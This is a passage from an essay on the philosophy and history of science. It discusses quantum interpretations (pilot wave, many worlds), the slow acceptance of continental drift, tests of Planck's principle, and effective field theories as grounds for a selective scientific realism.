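Mermin and Schack seem right about the logic, because one can drop the assumption for individual electrons and keep every prediction of quantum mechanics. But Dieks makes a good case that the proof was not the only obstacle. Hermann published her criticism in a little-read philosophical series, and by then Heisenberg had persuaded her that there was no need to look for hidden variables. When Bohm's papers appeared, Einstein, Wolfgang Pauli and Heisenberg objected to the theory's picture of the world rather than citing the proof as a refutation. Einstein noted, for example, that a particle shut in a box can be at rest in Bohm's theory even though anyone who opens the box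 and measures its momentum will find it moving.

Still, de Broglie, who had invented the pilot wave, admitted in 1953 that he had overrated the theorem, so it probably helped keep physicists from considering the theory. Pilot-wave theory predicts nothing new, but Bell was studying Bohm's version of it when he began to ask whether every theory with hidden variables must allow distant influences, and that question led to his own theorem. Physicists might have asked it much earlier if pilot-wave theory had been better known.

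### Whether many worlds should have won

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a broader charge in a series of essays in 2008. In *Many Worlds, One Best Guess*, he argues that since the same simple laws hold for every small system anyone has tested, the natural generalisation is that they hold for everything. He compares someone who says that large things obey different laws to someone who has seen only green emeralds and concludes that emeralds are green until 2020 and blue afterwards. If Schrödinger's equation holds for everything, including observers, the many worlds follow.

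He also argues that collapse would be an odd law, because it would be random and faster than light, and no one has stated exactly when it happens. In *The Dilemma* he claims that many worlds is strictly simpler because a computer program for it would need fewer lines. By this measure, only the length of the laws matters, not the number of worlds. He thinks physicists preferred collapse only because someone happened to propose it first. He suggests that if Everett's view had come first, a physicist who proposed collapse in 1957 would have had no evidence and no one would have listened.

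Yudkowsky thinks the fault lies with the rules of science, not with physicists for breaking them. The rules require a new theory to beat the old one in an experiment, and many worlds cannot do that if it predicts the same results. He prefers Bayesian reasoning, which starts by giving simpler hypotheses a higher probability and then adjusts for the evidence. In *Faster Than Science* he grants that science gets to the right answer eventually, but calls it "a highly inefficient processor of evidence".

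He is right that the order in which people think of theories is not evidence for any of them. The demand for new predictions also counts as much against collapse as against many worlds, if neither makes any. But it is much less clear that many worlds is the simpler theory once it has to predict what people see. To print the result an observer gets, a program that calculates every branch also needs a rule that picks out a branch with the right probability. Such a rule looks a lot like the one many worlds was supposed to do without.

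Probability is the most serious difficulty for many worlds. In the earlier example, one branch has the pointer on the left and the other has it on the right, and both certainly happen. It is hard to say what it means for the left to have a probability of 36 per cent, and counting the branches would give 50 per cent. David Deutsch and David Wallace have tried to derive the right figures from principles about how a rational person who expects to branch should bet. Critics reply that the principles already assume what they are supposed to prove. This matters because nearly all the evidence for quantum mechanics consists of how often various results occur. If many worlds cannot explain why observers should expect those frequencies, that evidence does not support it.

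The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that many worlds is the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics, provided that the theory describes the whole universe and that nobody discovers anything that changes it. But in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, he calls the inference from laboratory experiments to the other worlds "brittle". Newton's law of gravity is a reason for such caution, since trusting it in untested cases led astronomers to Neptune but failed to explain Mercury's orbit. Three-quarters of the respondents to *Nature*'s survey expect a more complete theory to supersede quantum mechanics, though most think parts of it will survive. *Why Many-Worlds Is Not The Rationally Favored Interpretation* argues that all the candidate interpretations are too unfinished for anyone to pick a favourite.

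Barely a third of the physicists in the survey chose Copenhagen, so they do not look much like people defending an old orthodoxy either. Yudkowsky quotes Planck's remark that a new truth wins when its opponents die, but CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports that opinions in the survey vary within every generation.

Experiments may decide part of the dispute. Physical collapse theories predict that superpositions of large enough objects will not last, while many worlds and pilot wave theory predict that they will if nothing disturbs them. In 2025 one group argued that the speed at which particles tunnel through a barrier contradicts pilot wave theory. That would be surprising, since the theory is designed to match the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics. The disagreement may be about what the experiment measured.

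Philosophers have not found a neutral way to choose between interpretations that make the same predictions. French and Saatsi, in *Scientific Realism and the Quantum*, describe this as a real case of a problem that antirealists usually raise in the abstract, in which very different accounts of the world fit the same evidence. Craig Callender, in the same volume, finds no neutral standard for settling the choice. Someone who most wants few laws will lean towards many worlds, and someone who most wants a single world with definite objects will lean towards the pilot wave, but neither preference comes from an experiment. Carl Hoefer responds by excluding quantum physics from his realism.

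### Whether a new interpretation would replace a framework

If physicists all adopted the many-worlds interpretation, they would keep Schrödinger's equation but change their view of what it describes. Quantum mechanics would then count as reinterpreted, much as Fresnel's laws were. The change would be smaller in one way, because physicists today have no shared picture to give up, whereas nearly all of Fresnel's successors believed in the ether.

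Pilot-wave theory would also keep Schrödinger's equation, but add a law for how particles move. Physical collapse theories would make the equation a limiting case that holds for small systems. This would replace the framework as relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, and experiments could confirm the change.

Saatsi would not count a change of interpretation against realism. He argues that the successes of quantum mechanics do not confirm any account of what the wavefunction represents, so a realist should not take a position on it. This is consistent, but it means that a realist can trust the theory about the colours of light that hydrogen emits and the behaviour of electronics while having no view on whether there is one world or many. It seems best to count a change of interpretation as the mildest kind of replacement, and to give it less weight than the change from classical to quantum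 physics, which altered the predictions as well as the picture of the world.

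## Continental drift and how long scientists keep a worse theory

Later measurements showed that geologists who rejected continental drift, the movement of continents across the Earth's surface, were wrong, whereas physicists who ignored pilot-wave theory gave up no correct predictions. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed continental drift in 1912 and argued for it at length in a 1915 book. Most geologists did not accept it until about 1968.

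The accepted theory was already in trouble when Wegener began. Most geologists had thought the Earth was shrinking as it cooled, and that mountains were wrinkles in its surface. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes describes two versions of this theory in *Continental Drift*. In Europe, Eduard Suess held that sea floor and dry land could change places as parts of the crust collapsed. This explained why India, Africa and South America have similar fossils, since land that later sank could once have joined them. In the United States, James Dwight Dana held that the continents and oceans had always been where they are.

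Three discoveries undermined the idea of a shrinking Earth. Geologists mapping the Alps and the Appalachians found that folding had shortened the layers of rock by hundreds of miles, far more than cooling could explain. Measurements of gravity showed that mountains float on denser material below them, an effect called *isostasy*, so a continent could not sink and become sea floor. Physicists also found that radioactivity heats the Earth from inside. In 1921 the Harvard geologist Reginald Daly complained of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, uses his remark to show that geology was ready for a new theory.

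### Wegener's case and the objections

Wegener started from the conflict between the fossils, which suggested that the continents had once been connected, and isostasy, which ruled out sunken land between them. He concluded that the continents had lain side by side and then moved apart. This also explained why the coasts on either side of the Atlantic fit together and why some of their rock formations match.

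Wegener's best evidence came from ancient climates. An ice age that peaked about 280 million years ago left traces over almost half the Earth, including some of the hottest deserts. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* explains that when Wegener drew the southern continents joined together, the traces clustered around the South Pole. This impressed even his critics.

Other parts of his case were weak. The British geologist Philip Lake objected that making the pieces of a puzzle fit is "not even a proof that the pieces belong to the same puzzle" (quoted in Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift*, 2016). Wegener also relied on longitude measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving west by ten metres a year or more. Continents move a few centimetres a year, so the measured speed was at least a hundred times too high.

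The best-known objection was that nothing could push a continent through solid rock. Wegener had suggested that small forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides did it. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were much too weak, and held that the crust was too rigid for drift. But the British geologist Arthur Holmes argued in the late 1920s that rock below the crust can be rigid during an earthquake, which lasts minutes, and still flow over millions of years. Scandinavia was known to be rising slowly because the ice that once weighed it down had melted, so the rock underneath must be able to flow. Holmes proposed that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in this rock, which carry the continents along like a conveyor belt.

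Textbooks often say geologists rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism. Oreskes calls this false, since geologists debated several mechanisms and many thought Holmes had found the right one. She seems right that the lack of a mechanism was not enough to make geologists reject the theory, because they had accepted ice ages decades earlier without agreeing on their cause. But Jeffreys made a stronger claim, that drift was physically impossible, and in 1930 nobody could test Holmes's currents.

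### Why American geologists resisted

American geologists were much more hostile to continental drift than European geologists were. William Scott of Princeton called the theory "utter damned rot" in 1923. Oreskes gives three reasons for the American reaction, all concerning ideas about good science that geologists held before they heard of Wegener.

American geologists believed in weighing the evidence for several hypotheses at once, a method they associated with democracy and free debate. Wegener seemed to have picked one grand theory first and then looked for facts to support it. Geologists attacked his theory but later praised plate tectonics for being just as broad and unifying.

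The second reason was a successful model of isostasy. In the version used by the American geodesists John Hayford and William Bowie, the rock under mountains is less dense than the rock under plains, down to the same depth everywhere. This model predicted the strength of gravity across the United States very precisely. But drifting continents should squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which was incompatible with the model. Americans kept the model and rejected drift, giving the model's success more weight than it deserved, much as Carnot's admirers did with the conservation of heat. The predictions depended mainly on how much mass was missing under a mountain, and a thick root of light rock would have accounted for that too.

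Third, geologists used the present as a guide to the past. For example, they inferred from a tropical-looking fossil that the rock had formed in the tropics. Such inferences would be less secure if the arrangement of land and sea had been completely different.

In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis offered Americans a way to explain the fossils without drift. They proposed that narrow strips of land, like the one at Panama, had joined the continents from time to time and then sunk. The only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were supposed to explain, but the idea was popular. In 1937 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a long survey of the evidence for drift, but it had little effect in North America.

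Other writers put more weight on what geologists had seen for themselves. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* points out that few Americans worked in the Southern Hemisphere, where much of the best evidence was. The geologist John Milsom complains that Oreskes overlooks how rare marine geologists were after the Second World War and how much the quality of data mattered. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes historians' claim that a 1926 symposium of American petroleum geologists turned their colleagues against Wegener, since Americans had already discussed drift extensively. It also argues that the symposium papers were not good enough to justify rejecting drift.

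### Magnetism and the sea floor

The new evidence came from magnetism. When lava cools, its magnetic minerals line up with the Earth's field, which is level at the equator and vertical at the poles. The angle at which the magnetism dips therefore records the latitude where the lava cooled:

tan(dip) = 2 × tan(latitude).

A dip of 49 degrees, for instance, means a latitude of about 30 degrees. Lavas in western India, now about 18 degrees north of the equator, have roughly this dip, but in the direction found in lavas that cool in the Southern Hemisphere.

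In the 1950s two British groups, led by Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn, found that many rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles. By the late 1950s, comparisons with India and Australia suggested that rocks of the same age on different continents pointed to different poles. If the poles alone had moved, as at first seemed possible, those rocks would have pointed to the same pole.

The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea of currents in the mantle, the thick layer of rock below the crust. He proposed that new sea floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans, spreads outwards, and sinks back at deep trenches. Geophysicists had meanwhile learned that the Earth's magnetic field reverses direction from time to time. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, and independently Lawrence Morley in Canada, combined the two ideas. If the sea floor spreads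 while the field reverses, rock on each side of a ridge should carry parallel stripes magnetised in alternate directions. The width of each stripe should be

speed of spreading × time between reversals.

The most recent reversal was about 780,000 years ago, so on a South Pacific ridge where each side moves about 4.5 centimetres a year, the stripe nearest the ridge should extend about 35 kilometres each way.

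This prediction was novel and demanding. The stripes had to match on both sides of a ridge, and their widths had to fit reversal dates that other scientists had obtained from lava on land. The US Navy had been paying for surveys of the sea floor for military reasons, so plenty of data already existed. By 1966 British and American scientists had confirmed the prediction.

In 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie, Robert Parker and Jason Morgan showed that the crust moves as a small number of rigid plates. By the early 1970s this theory, plate tectonics, was the basis of the earth sciences. Jeffreys still opposed it when he died in 1989.

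Geologists discarded the ideas that the Earth was shrinking and that continents were fixed, but they kept isostasy. They also kept Wegener's central claim that continents move, though Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, describe plate tectonics as quite different from his original theory. Wegener thought continents pushed through the sea floor, which his critics rightly considered impossible. In plate tectonics, plates carry the continents and sea floor together.

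### Normal science and Planck's remark

Kuhn thought that such loyalty to a framework is a normal part of science. In what he called *normal science*, researchers in a field agree on its concepts, on which problems are worth solving and on what counts as a good solution. They expect the methods that solved old problems to solve new ones. Those methods sometimes fail, but theory and experiment always disagree somewhere. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change*, Kuhn thought that scientists can ignore some of these anomalies, solve others within the framework and leave others for later researchers with better tools. Only a few are serious and persistent enough to make scientists doubt the framework.

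This account fits the long wait over Mercury's orbit fairly well, but fits drift less well. The shrinking-Earth theory was already failing in the 1920s, and geologists had an alternative. Kuhn's view that scientists won't give up a framework without a replacement explains why they wait for one, but not why they reject one that is available. The Polish physician Ludwik Fleck said more about such rejection in 1935. *Electromagnetic induction* (2023), which applies Fleck's ideas to a formula in physics textbooks, quotes his description of how a closed system of opinions survives. People first find a contradiction unthinkable, then fail to see it, and if they do see it, keep quiet about it or make "laborious efforts" to explain it away. The sunken strips of land look like one of these efforts.

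Max Planck took a gloomier view. In his autobiography he wrote that a new scientific truth wins not by convincing its opponents but because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" that already knows it. He had some reason to think so. *Water ascent in trees and lianas* recounts that his 1879 thesis on thermodynamics made no impression on his teachers, and that he thought Hermann von Helmholtz had not read it. But the same article notes that Helmholtz soon came to see the importance of the new thermodynamics, which counts against Planck's claim that a new idea has to wait for a new generation.

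### Tests of Planck's remark

If Planck was right, older scientists should be slower to accept a new theory. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in 1978 using British scientists' responses to Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published in 1859. They found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in whether scientists accepted evolution. Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, describes a test that followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence. It also reports a study of plate tectonics in which older geologists accepted the theory sooner than younger ones, perhaps because they had less to lose by changing their minds.

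The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields where these scientists had worked to 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

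After a star's death, the star's former collaborators published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. These outsiders produced about 38 per cent more papers that ranked among the most cited 1 per cent, but no more of the least cited ones, and they relied less on the dead scientist's work. Azoulay and his co-authors think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the stars, who do not seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals.

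This is good evidence that famous scientists influence the direction of research, but weak evidence for what Planck said. The 8.6 per cent increase is modest, and more papers from outsiders do not show that the star had been defending a worse theory. Azoulay and colleagues distinguish everyday research from large changes of framework, and note that studies of such changes have given Planck's claim little support. They also warn against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where huge teams work together.

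A larger study in *Science* in May 2026 covered 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020 (Steimer, 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*). The researchers called a paper disruptive if later papers cited it without citing the work it was based on, and novel if it combined earlier work from previously unconnected areas. As scientists got older, their papers became less disruptive but more novel. The average age of the work they cited rose by about a month for each year of their careers. Pittwire (2026) adds that the paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before their own first publication.

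An earlier analysis, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), found that scientists also criticise other papers more as they age, especially papers by younger people. This evidence is less convincing, because a computer program counted any citation that contrasted or compared two pieces of work as criticism. The analysis also could not establish causes, though a field's scientists usually grew older before its supply of new topics slowed.

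Age may also be partly a proxy for status. Cui and colleagues found that the references cited by people who succeeded early aged faster, and *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) argues that resistance often depends on established scientists' position and influence rather than on age alone. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2019) analysed 20 million biomedical papers and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. However, papers by a young first author and an experienced senior author also did well.

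Together, these studies suggest that older scientists are slower to take up new topics. But most of them seem to accept a new framework in their lifetimes when the evidence for it is strong.

### Where the time goes

How long scientists kept a worse theory can be misleading, because they may have had nothing better for most of that time. For four cases, the table divides the delay into the time before a better theory existed, the time from then until the evidence favoured it, and the time lost after that. The dates are approximate, and those in the last two columns depend on judgement.

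| Old view | No better theory | Evidence not yet in favour | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planets circle the Earth | 1,460 years (about 150 to 1609) | 20 years (to 1627) | 30 to 40 years |
| Continents stay in place | 65 years (1847 to 1912) | 25 to 45 years | 10 to 30 years |
| Acid and stress cause most ulcers | 70 years (1910 to 1983) | 5 years (to 1988) | 6 years (to 1994) |
| Nature obeys mirror symmetry | 29 years (1927 to 1956) | 6 months | A few weeks |

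Around the year 150, Claudius Ptolemy described the planets as moving on small circles whose centres travel around the Earth on larger ones. Nicolaus Copernicus put the Sun at the centre in 1543, but he also used circles, and his predictions were not much better overall. Critics could also point out that the stars showed no yearly shift, which the Earth's motion should cause, so it was reasonable to keep Ptolemy's system in 1560. Johannes Kepler replaced circles with ellipses in 1609, after finding that his best circular orbit for Mars was wrong by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. His planetary tables of 1627 were far more accurate than earlier ones, and most astronomers were using ellipses by the 1660s. If Copernicus's theory counts as the better one, the first period ends in 1543 and the second lasts about 80 years.

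Geologists were about 30 years late in accepting continental drift if du Toit's 1937 survey was sufficient evidence, or about 10 years late if they needed the magnetic evidence of the late 1950s. The later date seems more reasonable for geologists who had never worked in the Southern Hemisphere, though even they don't seem justified in having dismissed the theory as rot.

In 1983 the Australian doctors Robin Warren and Barry Marshall reported that a previously unknown bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, lives in the stomachs of many patients with inflammation and ulcers. Marshall drank a culture of it the next year. *On the Process of Becoming a Great Scientist* says he did this to overcome resistance to the idea. His stomach became inflamed but he didn't get an ulcer, so sceptics could still doubt that the bacterium caused ulcers. By about 1988 trials had shown that ulcers usually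 stopped coming back once doctors killed the bacteria, and in 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics.

The change in physics was much faster. *Parity* is the rule that the mirror image of any physical process can also happen at the same rate. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out that no one had properly tested it for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues lined up the spins of cobalt nuclei at very low temperature and found that more electrons came out at one end of the spin axis than at the other. A mirror placed alongside the nuclei would reverse their spin but not the direction of the electrons, so the mirror image would show a process that does not occur. Other physicists confirmed the result within days, in January 1957. Wolfgang Pauli, who had been ready to bet heavily on the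 opposite result, accepted it at once.

Physicists had a clear experiment that took only months. They had to change a single rule and could keep nearly all the rest of their theory, so they were not necessarily more open-minded than geologists. They had also overlooked a warning from 1928, when Richard Cox and his colleagues found an asymmetry in electrons from radium that hardly anyone followed up.

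In three of the four cases, by far the longest period is the one in which no one had thought of a better theory. The 56 years that astronomers spent with Mercury's anomaly were also such a period. This makes a present theory hard to judge, because scientists living through such a period can't tell how long it will last.

### The defence of delay

Some delay is a good thing, because most challenges to well-tested theories are wrong. Suppose that 1 new theory in 100 is right, and that early evidence seems to support 90 per cent of the right ones and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. The probability that a theory with such support is right is then

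0.01 × 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8 per cent.

A second independent test of the same quality raises this to 45 per cent, and a third to 88 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how a scientist could have good reason to doubt a theory after one successful test and accept it after three. By this reasoning, geologists in the 1920s could reasonably wait for more evidence than matching coastlines and fossils.

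Scientists also have to work with a theory for a long time to find out what it can do. Le Verrier would not have predicted Neptune if he had given up Newton's law when Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Kuhn's colleague Paul Feyerabend wanted scientists to develop many rival theories at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn thought this was harmful to the way modern science works, and impractical because a successful framework is so hard to build.

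Kuhn has a point about effort, but geologists could have followed Feyerabend's advice with little extra work. They could have kept using the accepted theory while a few of them looked for tests of drift. *Scientific novelty beyond the experiment* makes a similar distinction about peer review, where caution can prevent errors but can also delay legitimate work. In 1963, for example, two journals rejected Morley's paper on the magnetic stripes, although the data needed to check it were already accumulating. Reviewers could have recommended the paper without believing it, since readers could have compared its prediction with the surveys.

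## The Standard Model and general relativity as theories with known limits

Unlike most of Newton's followers, physicists today expect their basic theories, the Standard Model and general relativity, to fail somewhere, and they think they can tell in advance where each one is reliable. If they are right, present theories differ from past ones in a way that the second step of the pessimistic meta-induction assumes they do not.

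The Standard Model, which physicists completed in the 1970s, is a *quantum field theory*. It describes particles as disturbances in fields that fill space and obey quantum mechanics. Its matter particles are six kinds of quark, two of which make up protons and neutrons, and six kinds of lepton, which include the electron and three neutrinos. Photons carry the electromagnetic force, gluons carry the strong force that holds nuclei together, and W and Z bosons carry the weak force. The Higgs field gives the W, the Z, the quarks and the electron their masses. Theorists predicted a particle of this field in 1964, and physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found it in 2012.

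The Standard Model leaves out gravity. Physicists can combine it with general relativity where gravity is weak, but the combination stops giving usable predictions near the Planck energy, about 10²⁸ electronvolts. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery.) Galaxies also move as if they contained several times more matter than astronomers can see, and no particle in the Standard Model seems able to account for this *dark matter*. Neutrinos have mass, although the original model treated them as massless.

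### Fermi's theory of beta decay

Physicists therefore treat both theories as *effective theories*, meant to hold only up to a certain energy, with limits on how much unknown deeper physics can affect their predictions. The standard example is Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay, because physicists now know the deeper theory that it approximates.

In beta decay a neutron turns into a proton and gives off an electron and an antineutrino. In 1933 Fermi proposed that these four particles interact at a single point, with a strength G that he estimated from experiments. In the Standard Model the neutron emits a W boson, which then turns into the electron and the antineutrino. The W's contribution is proportional to

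g²/(M² − E²) = (g²/M²)(1 + E²/M² + E⁴/M⁴ + …),

where g measures how strongly the W interacts, M is its mass expressed as an energy, and E is the energy it carries. The W's mass is 80.4 GeV (billion electronvolts) and a decaying neutron supplies about 0.0013 GeV, so the second term is only about 3 parts in 10 billion. Without it, only a constant remains, and this constant is Fermi's:

G = √2 g²/8M² = √2 × 0.653² ÷ (8 × 80.4²) ≈ 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV².

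That is the measured value. The weak coupling g is about twice the electromagnetic coupling, so the weak force is weak at low energies only because the W boson is heavy.

Physicists can also use Fermi's theory to calculate an upper limit on the energies at which it works. In the theory, the chance that two particles interact grows with the square of their energy, and above around 600 GeV it exceeds 1. Physicists could work this out long before anyone could build a machine to reach such energies. The theory actually fails at an energy several times lower, near the mass of the W boson, which experimenters at CERN discovered in 1983.

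Fermi had also assumed mirror symmetry, which Wu's cobalt experiment contradicted in ordinary radioactive decay, at the low energies where Fermi's theory should have been most accurate. Physicists had to change the form of the interaction but kept the idea that four particles meet at a point. They can reliably estimate an effective theory's errors only if they have included every kind of term that nature allows.

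### Adding terms for unknown physics

Physicists can also build an effective theory without knowing what lies beneath it. Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, shows how this would work for Newton's law of gravity. One assumes that the law fails at some short distance r₀, and adds every correction that respects the law's symmetries:

F = (GMm/r²)(1 + a₁r₀/r + a₂(r₀/r)² + …).

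Experiments have to determine r₀ and the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on. Far from the attracting body, the corrections shrink, and each is much smaller than the one before. At distances close to r₀, they all matter equally, and the theory becomes useless because nobody can measure infinitely many numbers.

An astronomer in 1882 could have applied this recipe to Mercury. The first correction turns an orbit by πa₁r₀/(a(1 − e²)) radians per revolution, in the notation used earlier for Einstein's formula. Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds a century then require a₁r₀ to be about 8.9 kilometres. In general relativity r₀ is 2GM/c², or 2.95 kilometres for the Sun, so a₁ is 3. Unlike Hall's altered exponent, this correction would also have given the right answer for the other planets. But it would not have led anyone to doubt absolute time or the force of gravity. Later discoveries can therefore overturn the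 picture of the world that goes with an effective theory while leaving its equations usable.

Rivat points out that Newton's constant and the masses are not enough to form a length like r₀, which also requires a speed. Astronomers before Einstein could therefore estimate r₀ only by finding a discrepancy.

For the Standard Model, the recipe gives

Standard Model + (terms)/Λ + (terms)/Λ² + …,

where Λ is an energy at which unknown physics may begin to matter. The powers of Λ come from matching units. Every term in the model's basic formula must have the units of energy to the fourth power, so a term built from more fields, which would otherwise have too many powers of energy, has to be divided by powers of Λ. At an energy E its effect is then smaller than that of an ordinary term by a factor of E/Λ for each power. The only possible term with a single Λ gives neutrinos mass, so for most purposes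 the corrections begin at (E/Λ)².

*The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (Carroll 2021) sets Λ at 10¹¹ eV, an energy that physicists have thoroughly explored at the Large Hadron Collider. The collider reaches about 10¹³ eV, but the particles inside each proton share its energy. The table gives (E/Λ)² for the energies Carroll lists.

| Process | Energy per particle (eV) | Size of corrections |
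|---|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 | 10⁻²⁶ |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 | 10⁻²¹ |
| Binding of the electron in hydrogen | 13.6 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Fusion of two kinds of heavy hydrogen | 18 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Carroll's generous upper limit for everyday life | 1 billion | 10⁻⁴ |

These figures assume that the number multiplying each added term is not much larger than 1. They can also be misleading when a term allows something the Standard Model forbids. Some of the terms with Λ² would make protons decay, and with Λ at 10¹¹ eV all ordinary matter would fall apart in far less than a second. Experiments show that protons last more than 10³⁴ years on average, so either Λ is far higher for those terms or a deeper rule excludes them.

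### The decoupling theorem

In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved a theorem that explains why heavy particles matter so little at low energies. In a quantum field theory with light particles and very heavy ones of mass M, the heavy particles have only two effects at energies E far below M. They change the values of constants, such as masses and charges, that physicists have to measure anyway, and they add corrections that shrink as powers of E/M. The W boson affects processes in this way at the low energies where Fermi's theory works.

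The theorem holds only if the theory that remains after removing the heavy particles is *renormalisable*, meaning that a finite number of measurements is enough to remove the infinities that appear in its calculations. The heavy particles also must not interact more strongly the heavier they are. Particles that get their mass from the Higgs field break this condition. The top quark, for example, affects the ratio of the W and Z masses by an amount that grows with the square of the top quark's mass, and physicists used this to estimate its mass before they discovered it in 1995. The theorem also applies only to quantum field theories, so it gives no guarantee if the deeper theory is of some other kind.

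A related result resolved what Ruetsche (2025), in *A Problem of Scale*, calls the Renormalizability Puzzle. Most possible quantum field theories are not renormalisable, so it seemed remarkably lucky that the Standard Model is. The usual explanation relies on the *renormalisation group*, a method for lowering the highest energy that a theory covers, step by step, while adjusting its constants to keep its low-energy predictions the same. In 1984 Joseph Polchinski applied this method to the simplest kind of field and found that, within limits, a theory with any mixture of terms behaves at low energies like one with only the three renormalisable terms. On this account, the Standard Model is renormalisable because physicists have only observed nature at low energies.

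### Carroll's argument about everyday life

Carroll concludes that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life, meaning the rules for the particles and forces in ordinary objects. He takes these to be the Standard Model together with general relativity for weak gravity. He does not claim that these laws explain psychology or cover black holes, the early universe or dark matter.

He argues that a deeper theory could affect everyday life in only two ways. It could change how the known particles behave, but only by the tiny corrections in the table. Or it could add new particles and forces, but someone should already have noticed those.

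The reason is a feature of quantum field theory called *crossing symmetry*. If an unknown particle can bounce off an electron, the same interaction lets an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, annihilate and produce the unknown particle and its antiparticle. Anything that affects ordinary matter should therefore show up in colliders. Even if the detectors missed the particle, it would give the Z boson another way to decay and so shorten its life. Measurements of Z decays at CERN's previous large collider implied 2.984 ± 0.008 kinds of neutrino. The three known kinds account for this result, which rules out another particle that is lighter than half the Z's mass and interacts as strongly as a neutrino does.

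Neutrinos rarely interact with matter. About 10²¹ of them pass through a person in a lifetime, and roughly one hits an atom in the body. Colliders might have missed a heavier particle, but if its mass were 10¹¹ eV, a litre of space could contain at most about three such particles, because more would exceed the density of dark matter. So few seem unlikely to affect a living cell.

A new force could instead come from a field that, like gravity, is too weak for colliders to detect. Experiments show that any such force with a range of more than a tenth of a millimetre is weaker than gravity. One with a range of a thousandth of a millimetre could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but still only 10⁻²⁷ times as strong as electromagnetism.

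Carroll contrasts this with Newton's theory, which did not show where it would fail. It might have broken down for strong gravity, weak gravity, high speeds or antimatter. In a blog post, *The Effective Field Theory of Everyday Life, Revisited* (2011), he went further, writing that people now think the things around them consist of electrons, protons and neutrons held together by known forces, and that "a thousand years from now, we will still think precisely that." On this view, physicists will find that the Standard Model is limited, as Newton's mechanics turned out to be, but they will not conclude that electrons don't exist, as chemists did with phlogiston.

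The argument is strong because it doesn't require anyone to guess the deeper theory, though it does assume that theory looks like a quantum field theory at low energies. Carroll cites Weinberg's view that this follows from quantum mechanics, special relativity, the independence of distant experiments and the existence of particles at low energies. Weinberg called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously. Carroll also admits some loopholes, such as a force that depends on how the particles in an object are arranged, so that a brain produces it and a melon does not. He knows of no careful study of this possibility, though he sees little reason to make one. He also allows that quantum measurements might have hidden patterns, or that the world might not be entirely physical.

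The argument does not fully support the thousand-year prediction. The calculations limit how far new physics can change how electrons behave, but physicists still disagree about whether an electron is a particle with a path, part of a branching wavefunction or something else. The word "electron" will probably survive, as will the equations at low energies, but ideas about what an electron is could change a good deal.

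### Realism about part of a theory

Porter Williams, in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, proposes that realists should believe only what a theory implies at the distances where it is reliable. The renormalisation group helps them identify these parts of the theory, because it shows which features stay the same when the short-distance physics changes. Most philosophers instead interpret a theory by asking what the world would be like if it were exactly true. Williams argues that this has misled them, because it makes the fine details of quantum fields at the shortest distances seem all-important, though physicists have least reason to trust the theory there.

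James Fraser (2018) reaches a similar view by asking what will survive future science. He thinks this question may be hopeless in general but easier to answer for one theory at a time. In quantum field theory, he suggests believing in the long-distance correlations between a field's values at different places. The theory's successful predictions depend on these correlations, which are hardly affected by what happens at very short distances.

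The renormalisation group gives physicists a way to identify the trustworthy parts of a theory before a replacement arrives. This partly answers Kyle Stanford's hindsight objection, and so improves on the selective realism that historians tested on caloric. Dougherty, in *Effective and Selective Realisms*, describes the new approach as a relief after earlier philosophers had argued that realists must wait for something better than present quantum field theories.

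Rivat agrees with the strategy but doubts that it leaves realists anything definite to believe in. A quantum field has a value at every point of space, so it has infinitely many values, nearly all of which describe detail at distances too short for the theory to be reliable. He argues that a description with so much unwarranted detail is not even approximately true, so realists should not believe in continuous fields.

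The alternatives have problems too. The numbers describing correlations depend partly on how physicists set up the calculation, and an antirealist can accept them as summaries of possible measurements. Different versions of the calculation also mix kinds of particle together. Realists could replace the continuous field with a grid of points, but many grids give the same predictions, and nothing in the theory favours one of them.

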